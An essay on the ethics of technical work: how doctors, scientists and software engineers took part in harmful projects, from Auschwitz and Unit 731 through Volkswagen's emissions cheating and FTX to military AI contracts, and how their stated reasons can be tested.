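In 1977 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began studying how SS doctors had changed from healers into killers, a project he described in *Medicalized Killing in Auschwitz* (1982). He interviewed 28 former Nazi doctors, few of whom had worked in the camps, and 80 former prisoners who had worked in the medical blocks at Auschwitz.

Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, called his explanation doubling. A doctor who arrived at Auschwitz formed a second self that was complete enough to live and work there, and kept his earlier self for letters home and family leave. This differs from a split personality because the two selves know about each other. The doctor knew that he was choosing who went to the gas chambers, but his Auschwitz self did not think of it as murder. Lifton finds a mild version of doubling in ordinary medicine. Medical students may have to dissect a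 corpse on their first day, and they develop a "medical self" that is fairly used to death. He thinks the best doctors keep this self as small as they can.

Critics have complained that the theory lets the doctors off lightly. Lifton answered that a man is responsible for the doubling as well as for what his second self does. The objection that many of these doctors didn't need a second self is harder to answer. Doubling assumes a conflict between healing and killing that the mind has to manage. But Czech and colleagues describe a profession that had rewritten its ethics until murdering some patients counted as a service to the nation. A doctor who believed this could kill with a clear conscience and without a second self. Clauberg, who asked for his victims, does not seem to have been hiding from what he did.

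Lifton's idea of doubling fits better with the SS doctors who were sickened by their first selections, drank heavily and then got used to the work. Even for them, much of the evidence comes from interviews held more than 30 years later with men who had strong reasons to present themselves as divided. Doubling also doesn't show that they had to keep doing the work. Hans Münch, an SS bacteriologist at Auschwitz, refused to select arriving prisoners and kept his post, while other doctors made the selections. In 1947 a Polish court tried Münch with other members of the camp staff and acquitted only him.

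### Unit 731

Ishii Shiro, a Japanese army doctor, is said to have decided that his country needed germ weapons when he learned of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, describes his methodical approach. In 1933 a secret group of about ten doctors, all using false names, began testing whether experiments on prisoners were practical in Japanese-occupied Manchuria. Unit 731 followed in 1936, officially as an epidemic prevention and water supply department. By the end of 1939 Ishii's network had 10,045 staff in Tokyo and across China.

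Unit 731's doctors deliberately infected prisoners, most of them Chinese, exposed others to extreme cold and dissected some of them alive. Specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 dead at the main site at Pingfan, near the city of Harbin. The unit also attacked Chinese cities from the air. Two researchers in Ningbo have listed by name the 106 people who died after an attack there in 1940. Reed (2006), in *The United States and the Japanese Mengele*, gives an estimate of 400,000 deaths from disease in all. Tsuneishi, whose work is more careful, gives no total and judges the early attacks military failures. A captured medic said that the germ weapons killed more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers in 1942. The general staff lost all confidence in germ warfare, but the unit was still preparing a new bomb in 1945.

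Army doctors ran the first experiments, but Ishii soon needed university scientists. Eight assistant professors and instructors arrived from Kyoto Imperial University in the spring of 1938, and other academics worked for him part-time in their own laboratories. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* reports that the staff at Pingfan eventually reached about 3,000, including doctors and microbiologists from Japan's most prestigious universities.

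Ishii told new staff that their work was "completely opposite" to a doctor's duty to cure disease, according to *Cultural context in medical ethics*, so it is hard to argue that they had a different idea of medical ethics. After the war the scientists said that they had been preparing defences against other countries' germ weapons, according to *Japan's lack of accountability for conducting research on deadly pathogens* (Tokuda, 2020). That might explain work on vaccines, but not the attacks on cities.

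The philosopher Takashi Tsuchiya gives two better reasons why so few resisted. Anyone who refused in wartime Japan risked being called a traitor, and the order to go to China often came from a doctor's own head professor, who controlled the department's clinic, teaching and research. Yoshimura Hisato, who led the frostbite experiments, said he joined on his professor's orders. But he also denied cruelty for which there is plenty of other evidence, so his account may not be reliable.

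Doctors also deferred to their superiors in a separate crime at Kyushu Imperial University, where surgeons operated on captured American airmen and killed them. According to a trial summary held by the University of Virginia School of Law, a lecturer named Morimoto found the operations strange but felt unable to refuse his superior. If anyone refused to join Unit 731, little record of it survives. Refusing would probably have ended a junior doctor's academic career. A professor under contract in Tokyo or Kyoto presumably had more freedom to decline.

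American investigators began questioning the unit's officers in September 1945, but the officers concealed the human experiments for more than a year. Then the Soviet Union announced that it meant to prosecute. When the Americans questioned Ishii again, he confirmed the main claims, and he and his colleagues got immunity in return for their data. Reed describes memos, found by Tsuneishi in 2005, showing that US military intelligence also gave the scientists cash, food and entertainment worth up to 200,000 yen. General Charles Willoughby, who ran the operation, called this "a mere pittance".

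An army task force quoted by BioEdge concluded that the data mattered far more to national security than any prosecution. This was a serious argument, because war with the Soviet Union looked possible and a public trial would have revealed the results to everyone. The last American investigators wrote that their own laboratories could not have obtained such information because of "scruples attached to human experimentation". The United States gave up the trials to get the data, but the historian Sheldon Harris, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*, judged it to be of minor significance at best.

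The U.S. government was meanwhile prosecuting German doctors on similar evidence. *U.S. Responses to Japanese Wartime Inhuman Experimentation after World War II*, by Brody, Leonard and colleagues, gives some of the credit for the German trials to John Thompson, a Canadian physician who influenced American policy in Germany. Nobody played a similar role in Japan. BioEdge adds that Unit 731 left no maimed survivors to move newspaper readers. The victims' nationality probably mattered too, because in 1948 an American military court convicted staff from Kyushu University, whose victims were Americans.

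### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty against making or stockpiling germ weapons. The next year its leaders secretly founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially belonged to the civilian microbiology industry. It produced vaccines and medicines, which made the cover convincing, but its main purpose was to develop new weapons. Much of the inside story comes from Ken Alibek, an army doctor from Kazakhstan who became its deputy head and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, draws on many more witnesses.

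Scientists as well as generals had pushed for the programme. Political persecution had crippled Soviet genetics for a generation, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, saw military money as a way to catch up with the West. The new institutes offered young graduates good pay, housing and foreign equipment that an ordinary laboratory could not get. The work was compartmentalised, so they learned its purpose in stages, each with a ready-made justification. Those with the least access heard that the institutes worked on civilian products. People with more access heard that the secret work was a defence against foreign germ weapons, and only a smaller group learned that it was for attack.

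Alibek, who was told more than most, writes that early in his career a security officer informed him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, and that the Americans were lying. Alibek believed him. President Nixon had in fact ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but a young Soviet officer could not check this. American intelligence may have added to the confusion. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued in 2000 that it had used double agents to make Moscow think the programme was continuing in secret.

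Alibek was therefore much like a physicist in 1942 who feared a German bomb, except that he knew from the start that his own side was breaking a treaty. His fear also lasted longer, because there was no Cold War equivalent of Germany's surrender to make him reconsider. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites as a Soviet inspector and found no sign of a programme. He resigned within weeks and moved to the United States later in 1992. Unlike most of the scientists at Los Alamos, he left when his reason for the work no longer held. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed, so he gave up much less than he would have five years earlier.

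His memoir is not always reliable. As a student he concluded that Soviet troops had deliberately caused an epidemic near Stalingrad in 1942, and he says his professor warned him never to repeat it. Later researchers have argued that the outbreak was probably natural. The professor's warning is still believable, and it would have shown him that military doctors could not say such things openly.

Refusals are hard to trace here too. A civilian who turned down a post before learning any secrets would mainly have lost one of the best jobs in Soviet biology. Leaving later was harder, since people with secret clearances could seldom travel abroad and the KGB watched them, but some did leave. Igor Domaradskij, a leading plague specialist in the programme, moved to a civilian institute in 1987 after years of quarrelling with his director. By his own account, in *Biowarrior* (2003), the quarrel was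 mostly about science and management. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

### Careers afterwards

Most of the German and Austrian doctors involved in Nazism were back at work by 1946. West German courts convicted some of the T4 staff, but all of those convicted had left prison by 1954. In 1952, a French court sentenced the doctors Otto Bickenbach and Eugen Haagen to forced labour for life over crimes at the Natzweiler camp. Three years later, both were free and practising medicine in Germany. Heinrich Gross, who had taken part in the murder of children at a Vienna clinic, built a career on research into their preserved brains. In the 1970s, as a court psychiatrist, he had one of the clinic's survivors locked up for years by declaring him a dangerous criminal.

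*Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that the unit's staff went on to become professors, university presidents and heads of companies and medical associations. Yoshimura, for example, became president of a medical university in Kyoto. With such men in charge, the profession avoided discussing the unit's experiments for decades. According to Japan Press (2018), Kyoto University awarded a doctorate to another of the unit's officers in September 1945, a month after Japan's surrender. His thesis described experiments on monkeys that "complained of" headaches, and scholars suspect that the experiments were actually done on people.

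The Soviet Union imprisoned 12 Japanese servicemen for germ warfare after a trial at Khabarovsk in 1949. One killed himself shortly before his release, and the rest were home by 1956. No one stood trial for Biopreparat, and General Yuri Kalinin, who had run it, stayed in charge through the 1990s as it became a commercial business. A medical regulator eventually brought disciplinary charges against the South African doctor Wouter Basson over a later germ weapons programme.

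In the 1990s the United States and its allies again paid germ weapons scientists from a former enemy, this time through grants for peaceful research. The grants had a better justification than Willoughby's payments for the results of past experiments, because they gave unemployed experts a reason not to sell their skills to another weapons programme.

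## How software staff carry out harmful decisions and how much they can know

Biopreparat's young biologists learned the purpose of their work in stages, if they learned it at all. A software company can divide its work even more finely, because programmers routinely use each other's code without knowing who wrote it or what else it does. Some engineers who build harmful software know exactly what it is for. Others know only their own part, and the people who train AI models often finish before anyone has decided how the models will be used. What an engineer can know limits what she can refuse and how much anyone can fairly blame her.

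### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a new diesel engine, the EA 189, for cars it hoped to sell in the United States. Strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that harm the lungs, would apply in full from the 2007 model year. The managers in charge concluded that they could not build a diesel that would both meet the limits and attract enough American buyers. Volkswagen admitted what they did instead in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

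American regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. Each test followed a published sequence of speeds, which Volkswagen's software could detect. During a test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength and the car passed. On the road it cut them back, and emissions were sometimes 35 times the legal limit. Cheating made the cars easier to sell. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used similar software in its larger diesels, which cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Injecting less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, more luggage space and longer gaps between services.

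Volkswagen's engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, and at least one immediately saw the problem. In May 2006 this engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning it existed to beat the test, and that they could not use it in that form in America. A manager authorised it anyway. That autumn junior engineers objected, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November the head of development heard what the software did, decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. A heated meeting in October 2007, under a new head of department, ended the same way.

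In 2012 parts began to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who both told them to destroy the document they had used in the explanation. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen on a dynamometer. Some engineers had doubts about this too and asked their superiors to decide, and a senior manager approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen added it to cars already on the road during maintenance and told customers that the update was an improvement.

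Most firms would tell an uneasy engineer to ask someone more senior. At Volkswagen, engineers did this, received approval and carried on, and their objections did not change the project.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University tested two of the cars on the road and found emissions up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around March 2014, and the company then gave California's regulators false explanations for more than a year. On 18 August 2015 senior managers approved a script for the next meeting with the regulators that would still hide the real cause. The next day an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. As the company prepared to confess, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents.

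Volkswagen executives blamed a "couple of software engineers", according to The Register (2016). One engineer, James Liang, contradicted them when he pleaded guilty. Liang had worked in the diesel department in Germany since 1983 and moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars, Courthouse News reported. He admitted that members of the team that designed the engine had agreed in 2006 to cheat, and an American court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. The US Department of Justice announced in 2017 that the company itself was guilty of three felonies. Volkswagen's admissions are good evidence of what its engineers knew, since the company had nothing to gain by exaggerating it. They are weaker evidence of what top executives knew, because the supervisors they describe all ranked below the management board.

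In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud in the diesel emissions scandal. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison. Hanno Jelden, a former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months. The other two, including Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the brand's former head of development, received suspended sentences, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025).

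The fourth man, a former head of department, was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities, according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), so he was probably the one who ignored the script. He was still convicted, because the court counted each man's guilt from when he learned of the software. The four called themselves scapegoats. The presiding judge partly agreed, saying that many people had divided up the work within a very hierarchical system and that some with key roles had never faced charges. But the fact that others escaped charges does not excuse a manager who knew. The verdicts were open to appeal, and six more defendants went on trial in November 2026, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported.

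### FTX's "allow negative" setting

The code at the centre of the FTX fraud looked much more ordinary. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held billions of dollars for its customers. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned most of Alameda Research, a firm that traded on the exchange. FTX's software normally sold off a customer's positions if losses used up the collateral in the account. In July 2019 FTX's programmers added a setting called "allow negative" and switched it on for Alameda, which could then keep trading and withdrawing money with a balance below zero.

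Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023 that Bankman-Fried had told him and another programmer, Nishad Singh, to add the setting. On the day of the change, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

The setting could have been legitimate, since exchanges often extend credit to firms that trade in large volumes, and FTX gave credit to other firms. But Alameda's credit line eventually reached $65 billion. Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had at first said Alameda could withdraw money as long as the total stayed below FTX's trading revenue. Within months Wang noticed that Alameda had withdrawn about $200 million, when revenue was about $150 million. Bankman-Fried told him to count Alameda's holdings of FTX's own digital token as well, and Wang accepted this. Wang knew from the start what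 the code did, but he said he learned its purpose only gradually.

Adam Yedidia, another FTX developer, knew less. In June 2022 he saw that Alameda apparently owed the exchange about $8 billion and asked Bankman-Fried whether things were all right. Bankman-Fried replied that the company was no longer "bulletproof" but would recover. Yedidia stayed until November, the month FTX collapsed, and resigned after learning that Alameda had used customers' deposits to pay its lenders.

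Bankman-Fried received 25 years in prison. Wang and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him, and in late 2024 a judge spared both prison. Yedidia testified under immunity. All three witnesses had reason to say they understood the fraud late, so the code and its date are more reliable evidence than their recollections.

### Knowing only a part

Most programmers have less information than Wang did. The Manhattan Project's production plants show how far an employer can take compartmentalisation. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many straight out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a certain range. They were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and most learned this when the rest of the country did. Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who oversaw the plant, recalled that in a production contest the women beat the scientists who had developed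 the machines. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

These workers knew that they were doing secret war work, so a pacifist could have refused it. But a woman who supported the war and would have objected to an atomic bomb had no way of knowing that she was helping to build one. Ignorance also put the staff in danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague from Los Alamos found people at Oak Ridge handling uranium in ways that might have started a chain reaction. Feynman told the army that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the danger to the staff, and the army let him.

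Subcontracting can keep people from knowing what their work is for, though software firms rarely plan this secrecy carefully. The Intercept reported in 2019 that people doing piecework online had labelled images for Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage with AI, without knowing what the images were for.

A contractor's staff can also know what the software they work on is for. In November 2006 a Volkswagen employee asked an engineer at IAV, a Berlin firm that Volkswagen half owned, to help design the emissions software, and the engineer agreed. IAV staff later went on test drives in the United States to check that it worked. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, an IAV manager knew the software's purpose by 2008, told staff to keep working on it and had them send Volkswagen's requests about it through him. IAV agreed to pay a $35 million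 fine.

Reusable components separate programmers from the results of their work without anyone intending it. Someone who publishes free code for recognising faces will never hear of most of the products that contain it. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with contributors to a program for making deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people. The contributors felt they had little control over how others used the program, since an open-source licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose.

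Some firms also restrict what their staff can find out. A former Google employee told Nolan that after staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because Google had never clearly announced it. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect a customer's secrets, but secrecy also prevents engineers from objecting to contracts they don't know about.

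Dividing up the work also affects whom engineers hold responsible. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the “AI Supply Chain”* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Guidelines on responsible AI include questions for engineers about how a system might harm people. The interviewees often felt that they had neither the power nor the knowledge to answer these questions, or that it was not their job. They built systems from parts that many people worked on, and tended to place responsibility with the previous or next person in the chain.

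An engineer who cannot find out how a customer uses her model cannot fully assess the harm, and the customer may not assess it either, assuming that she already has. Widder and Nafus recommend "located accountability", an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. It holds an engineer responsible for what she can see and affect from her own position, including her dealings with the people whose work she builds on and those who use hers. This is more realistic than asking her to answer for the whole system. Widder and Nafus's sample was too small to show how common these attitudes are, and what people say about responsibility in an interview may differ from what they do at work.

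Software staff often know enough to recognise an ethical problem but have trouble acting on it. Many of the practitioners in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* knew enough about a request to consider it unethical. The concerns that engineers described to Widder and colleagues in 2023 included privacy, surveillance, advertising and military work, and ranged from single bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. The engineers could act on some of the narrower concerns, such as the fault in the crane simulation, but even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve theirs, because they feared for their jobs or because their concerns conflicted with the company's incentives. A narrow fault can still do great harm, as when the British Post Office prosecuted branch managers using figures from its faulty Horizon software.

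### When someone else chooses the use later

A general-purpose model is an AI system that people can use for many purposes, most of which its builders did not choose. When a company runs such a model on its own servers, it can usually monitor requests for misuse and cut off customers who break its rules. On a classified network, the armed forces control who can see the requests and answers, and most of the people who trained the model lack the clearance to see them. Under the 2026 agreement, Google also cannot veto lawful uses.

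This also weakens the engineers' claim to special knowledge. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that Google was offering models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. The people who built Gemini know in general how it makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on intelligence reports they have never read, so they can give only a general warning.

A Gemini engineer usually does not know about a particular military operation, but she knows who the customer is and how broad the terms are, so she can predict the likely kinds of use. This weakens the excuse "I did not know". For example, legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can already buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. An engineer who has read this cannot claim to be surprised if it happens. She could reasonably give less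 weight to more remote possibilities. The DeepMind researcher thought current models were too large and too slow to run on a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later ones.

Programmers who write spreadsheets and operating systems contribute very slightly to what armies do with them, and an army could easily find a substitute. The link between work and harm is closer when one of a few leading AI companies negotiates a contract with a named military customer, but it is still much looser than at Volkswagen. A researcher who makes a model better at summarising documents may have helped to produce both hospital letters and lists of targets, and she deserves only a small share of the blame for the targets.

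Refusing is also harder when the product is general-purpose. A Volkswagen engineer could decline to write one function and carry on designing engines. Most Gemini engineers are not asked to write targeting software, but when they improve the model's reasoning, they improve it for every customer. To avoid helping one customer, they would have to stop working on the model and give up their work on its medical and scientific uses too.

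A few engineers install the model on the classified network, adapt it, and change its safety filters if the government asks. They know the customer and may know the purpose, so they can still refuse to do the task. Most of the people who signed the protest letter probably do other work.

One reasonable argument for withholding information from engineers is that a government cannot tell a supplier's whole staff how it chooses targets. Congressional committees and inspectors general can also examine secret programmes that engineers cannot. An engineer who trusts those bodies can reasonably leave the checking to them. An engineer who does not trust them has a reason to avoid the work, because she cannot check how it is used, but her ignorance is not evidence that anyone has misused it.

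### What a worker can reasonably find out

An engineer who knows what her code does may need little more information to judge it. If the code makes sense only as a way of deceiving someone, as Volkswagen's did, she can see the problem without a lawyer, and she learns nothing new about it from a manager's approval. Wang's position was harder at first, because credit for a trading firm can be legitimate. But he could have been expected to ask whose money would cover Alameda's losses. He also had access to the accounts, so when they no longer matched the first explanation, he could have checked the second one himself.

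Someone who sees only part of a project can ask who the customer is, what the finished product will do and why a feature has to be secret. A senior engineer can usually ask these questions at little risk, but it is unreasonable to expect the same persistence from a pieceworker labelling images or someone whose visa depends on the job. Feynman's experience suggests that asking about safety may help, since a manager who would dismiss a moral objection may still worry that the product will fail. A refusal to answer is a reason to investigate further, though it does not prove wrongdoing.

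If guilt begins with knowledge, as it did for the Braunschweig court, employees have a reason not to ask. American law partly removes that reason through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said the doctrine requires that a person believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. This seems a sensible moral test too. Under it, a contractor's engineer who guessed what the emissions software was for and deliberately avoided finding out would be culpable, but an operator at Oak Ridge who had no idea what she was making would not.

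Nobody can expect an engineer who builds a general-purpose model to know what users on classified systems type into it. But before she joins a team, or when a contract changes, she can ask who the customers are, which uses the terms forbid, whether anyone independent can inspect the records, and whether the company can withdraw the model. These questions are useful only if she knows the contract exists, and in 2026 some Google employees could have learned that only from the press.

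## The reasons people gave for doing the work

Engineers who find out what their work is for and still decide to do it usually have a reason, and the same few reasons recur in very different projects. Joseph Rotblat heard several of them at Los Alamos, and forty years later the computer scientist David Parnas heard others from colleagues who were taking money for missile defence.

### Eight reasons and how to test them

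Most of these reasons depend on a factual claim, such as one about what an enemy is building or who else would take the job. Someone who is really acting on the reason will want to know whether the claim is true and will reconsider if it isn't, while someone who is rationalising tends to avoid finding out, or produces a new reason when the old one fails. The tests in the table all rely on this difference.

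| Reason | Sound when | A rationalisation when | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else will do it | An equally good replacement is ready, and refusing would have no other effect | Nobody has checked, or the replacement would be slower or less able | Name the replacement and estimate the delay |
| The enemy will get it first | There is good evidence of a rival project, and having the weapon would protect people from it | The work goes on after the rival has dropped out | Decide in advance what news would make you stop |
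| I only make the tool | Most uses are harmless, and the maker cannot tell who will misuse it | The tool is useful mainly for doing harm | Ask whether anyone would buy it if the harmful use were impossible |
| Others decide on its use | A lawful and accountable body decides, and knows the relevant facts | The specialist knows something important and keeps quiet | Check whether the decision-makers have heard what you know |
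| It will shorten the war | The enemy cannot quickly copy or counter it | The promised end keeps moving | Write down the date by which it should have worked |
| I can do more good inside | She has influence over a particular decision | She never uses the influence, for fear of losing it | Name the change you want, and when you will leave without it |
| The research is valuable anyway | The funder knows what it is likely to get | The proposal promises something the researcher thinks impossible | Tell the funder in writing what you expect to deliver |
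| I have a family and a career | Refusing would cause serious hardship, and the work does much less harm than that | Similar work is available elsewhere, or the harm is grave | Look for another job, and see whether you would take it for slightly less pay |

Fritz Haber argued that gas would shorten the First World War. He could have set a date by which it should have done so, and stopped working on it if the war was still going on by then. Ken Alibek, of the Soviet germ weapons programme, did better. He had believed that the United States had a programme too, and he resigned soon after inspecting the old American sites and finding no sign of one.

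Ernst Wolfgang Topf claimed that others had misused his firm's products, which would have been a fair defence of its malting equipment but not of the ventilation it supplied for gas chambers. The same defence is easy to make for a general-purpose AI model, since most of its buyers want it for something harmless. But an engineer who adapts the model for one customer is doing more than making a tool, and needs a reason that justifies working for that customer.

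Family and career differ from the other reasons because they don't affect whether the work is harmful. Philosophers distinguish a justification, which makes an act right, from an excuse, which makes the person less to blame for a wrong one. Hardship is usually an excuse, and it excuses less when the harm is worse. An engineer who will have to leave the country if she loses her job deserves a good deal of sympathy if she writes a feature that misleads customers, but the same hardship would excuse very little if she were designing an oven for a death camp.

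### David Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars, was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Its computers would have to count the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check for misses during an attack that might last only 30 minutes. In May 1985 the SDI office invited Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel advising on this software at $1,000 a day. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (1987), a German essay about his decision not to work on SDI, he recalled hearing that the program was a way out of the arms race.

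Parnas was not opposed to weapons. He had consulted for the US Naval Research Laboratory for more than a decade and had helped develop software for the A-7 fighter-bomber. He went to the panel's first meeting, wrote a set of papers on the problems it faced, and resigned on 28 June. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his argument that large programs become reliable only when people use them for a long time and correct the errors. Parnas argued that nobody could do this with SDI, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear attack, and that even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good grounds for trusting it.

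Other specialists disagreed. Commander James Offutt, of the SDI office, said current methods were probably inadequate but that the purpose of a research programme was to find better ones, and he thought computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, another member of the panel, was unconvinced either way about whether the software was feasible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft among the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Anyone who held one of these views could honestly take SDI money.

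Parnas was more troubled by colleagues who agreed with him and took the money anyway. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said that scientists who knew Reagan's missile shield wasn't real had told him, "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. Officers in the SDI office thought a higher authority should work out what was best for peace, and their own job was to get more funds. In his letter to Offutt, Parnas wrote that many people saw the programme as a "pot of gold" and its problems as "fun to work on".

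He answered these reasons in a 1987 essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*. When colleagues said the money would advance computer science, he replied that he doubted it and that it was beside the point. Taking money for a shield he knew was impossible seemed to him like fraud. This is a good answer to a researcher who lets the funder believe in the shield, but it is less convincing against one who states plainly in her proposal that she expects only to improve methods of checking programs. After all, Offutt himself described SDI as research, although the president had promised taxpayers something else.

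Parnas also rejected the idea that the decision belonged to someone else. According to a Stanford University summary of his guidelines, professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore moral standards and must make sure they are solving a real problem. He wrote in his resignation letter that scientists had a duty to tell the president and the public that they had no technology that could do the job, though he did not claim a right to overrule the president.

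Other colleagues told him that the government had already decided and would spend the money whatever he did, so his resignation would not stop the programme. Parnas agreed that it wouldn't, but compared his decision to not dropping litter. One person's restraint does not clean up a street, but the street cannot become clean unless individuals make that choice. If everyone who knew that the shield could not be trusted refused to work on it, there would be no programme. This is true, but it doesn't show that one refusal achieves anything when most of the others are going to agree to do the work.

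The panel continued without him and reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible. It criticised the SDI office's contractors for treating software as something to add at the end, and recommended building the shield from loosely connected parts that engineers could test separately. Parnas replied that this assumed each battle station could do its basic work without data from the others, which he thought false. Nobody built the shield Reagan described, but its cost, the physics of the weapons and the end of the Cold War explain that better than his resignation does. On the scale for judging refusals, his resignation rates as having no effect on the work.

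Refusing did Parnas little harm. He had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised when he didn't, and he had a university post in any case. Employees of the contractors had more to lose. Richard Ruquist, a physicist who had worked on missile defence since 1966, resigned from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that the decision had profoundly affected his family and his career.

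### George the chemist and Glover's bandits

The replacement argument is that refusing to do the work is pointless because someone else will do it. Bernard Williams gave philosophers their standard example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will probably push the research along faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

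A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, has to tell George to take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, or at least far too quick. He argued that George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make up his life, and that George can't reasonably be expected to drop it whenever other people's plans make that the efficient thing to do. Williams also thought that each of us is responsible for our own actions in a way that we are not for other people's.

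Williams didn't think this always settles the matter. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim comes upon a captain who is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. The prisoners' lives are in immediate danger, whereas nobody knows how much harm George would prevent by working slowly.

In real life, George would also have to ask how the older chemist knows who would otherwise take the job, and whether to trust him on this when he wants to recruit George. Taking the job does good only if George is less productive than his rival would have been, so he would have to limit his work without losing the job, and hide this from his employer for years.

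Politicians use the same argument about arms exports. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary told Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would happily take its place with fewer scruples. His argument would have some force if Britain's export rules had blocked sales that a competitor would have allowed, which could be checked. If the rules had blocked nothing, Britain would have been no more scrupulous than other sellers.

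Jonathan Glover took up the problem in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He separated the replacement argument from the claim that one's own contribution is too small to matter. He challenged the second claim by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a hundred villagers at lunchtime, each stealing one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as they did the week before. Glover concluded that when many tiny contributions add up to a harm, each person has to count a share of the total. This applies directly to an engineer who has made a small improvement to a large system.

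The replacement argument is harder to answer, because if someone else is certain to do identical work, refusing leaves the victims no better off. Glover replied by pointing to side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. He also considered a principle taken from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Someone who follows that principle refuses regardless of what others will do. Glover saw its appeal but did not accept that people should follow it however much harm it did to others, since a person could avoid doing wrong herself while making things worse for everyone else.

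The replacement argument is therefore best treated as a claim about how much good a refusal would do. That depends on how long it takes to find a substitute and how able the substitute is, which vary a great deal from job to job. Harmful work is still harmful if someone else would have done it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison over the fraud at the energy company Enron, said that if he had objected, the company would have found another finance chief. He added that this was no excuse, just as a murderer is not excused because someone else would have committed the murder.

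### Experiments on the replacement argument

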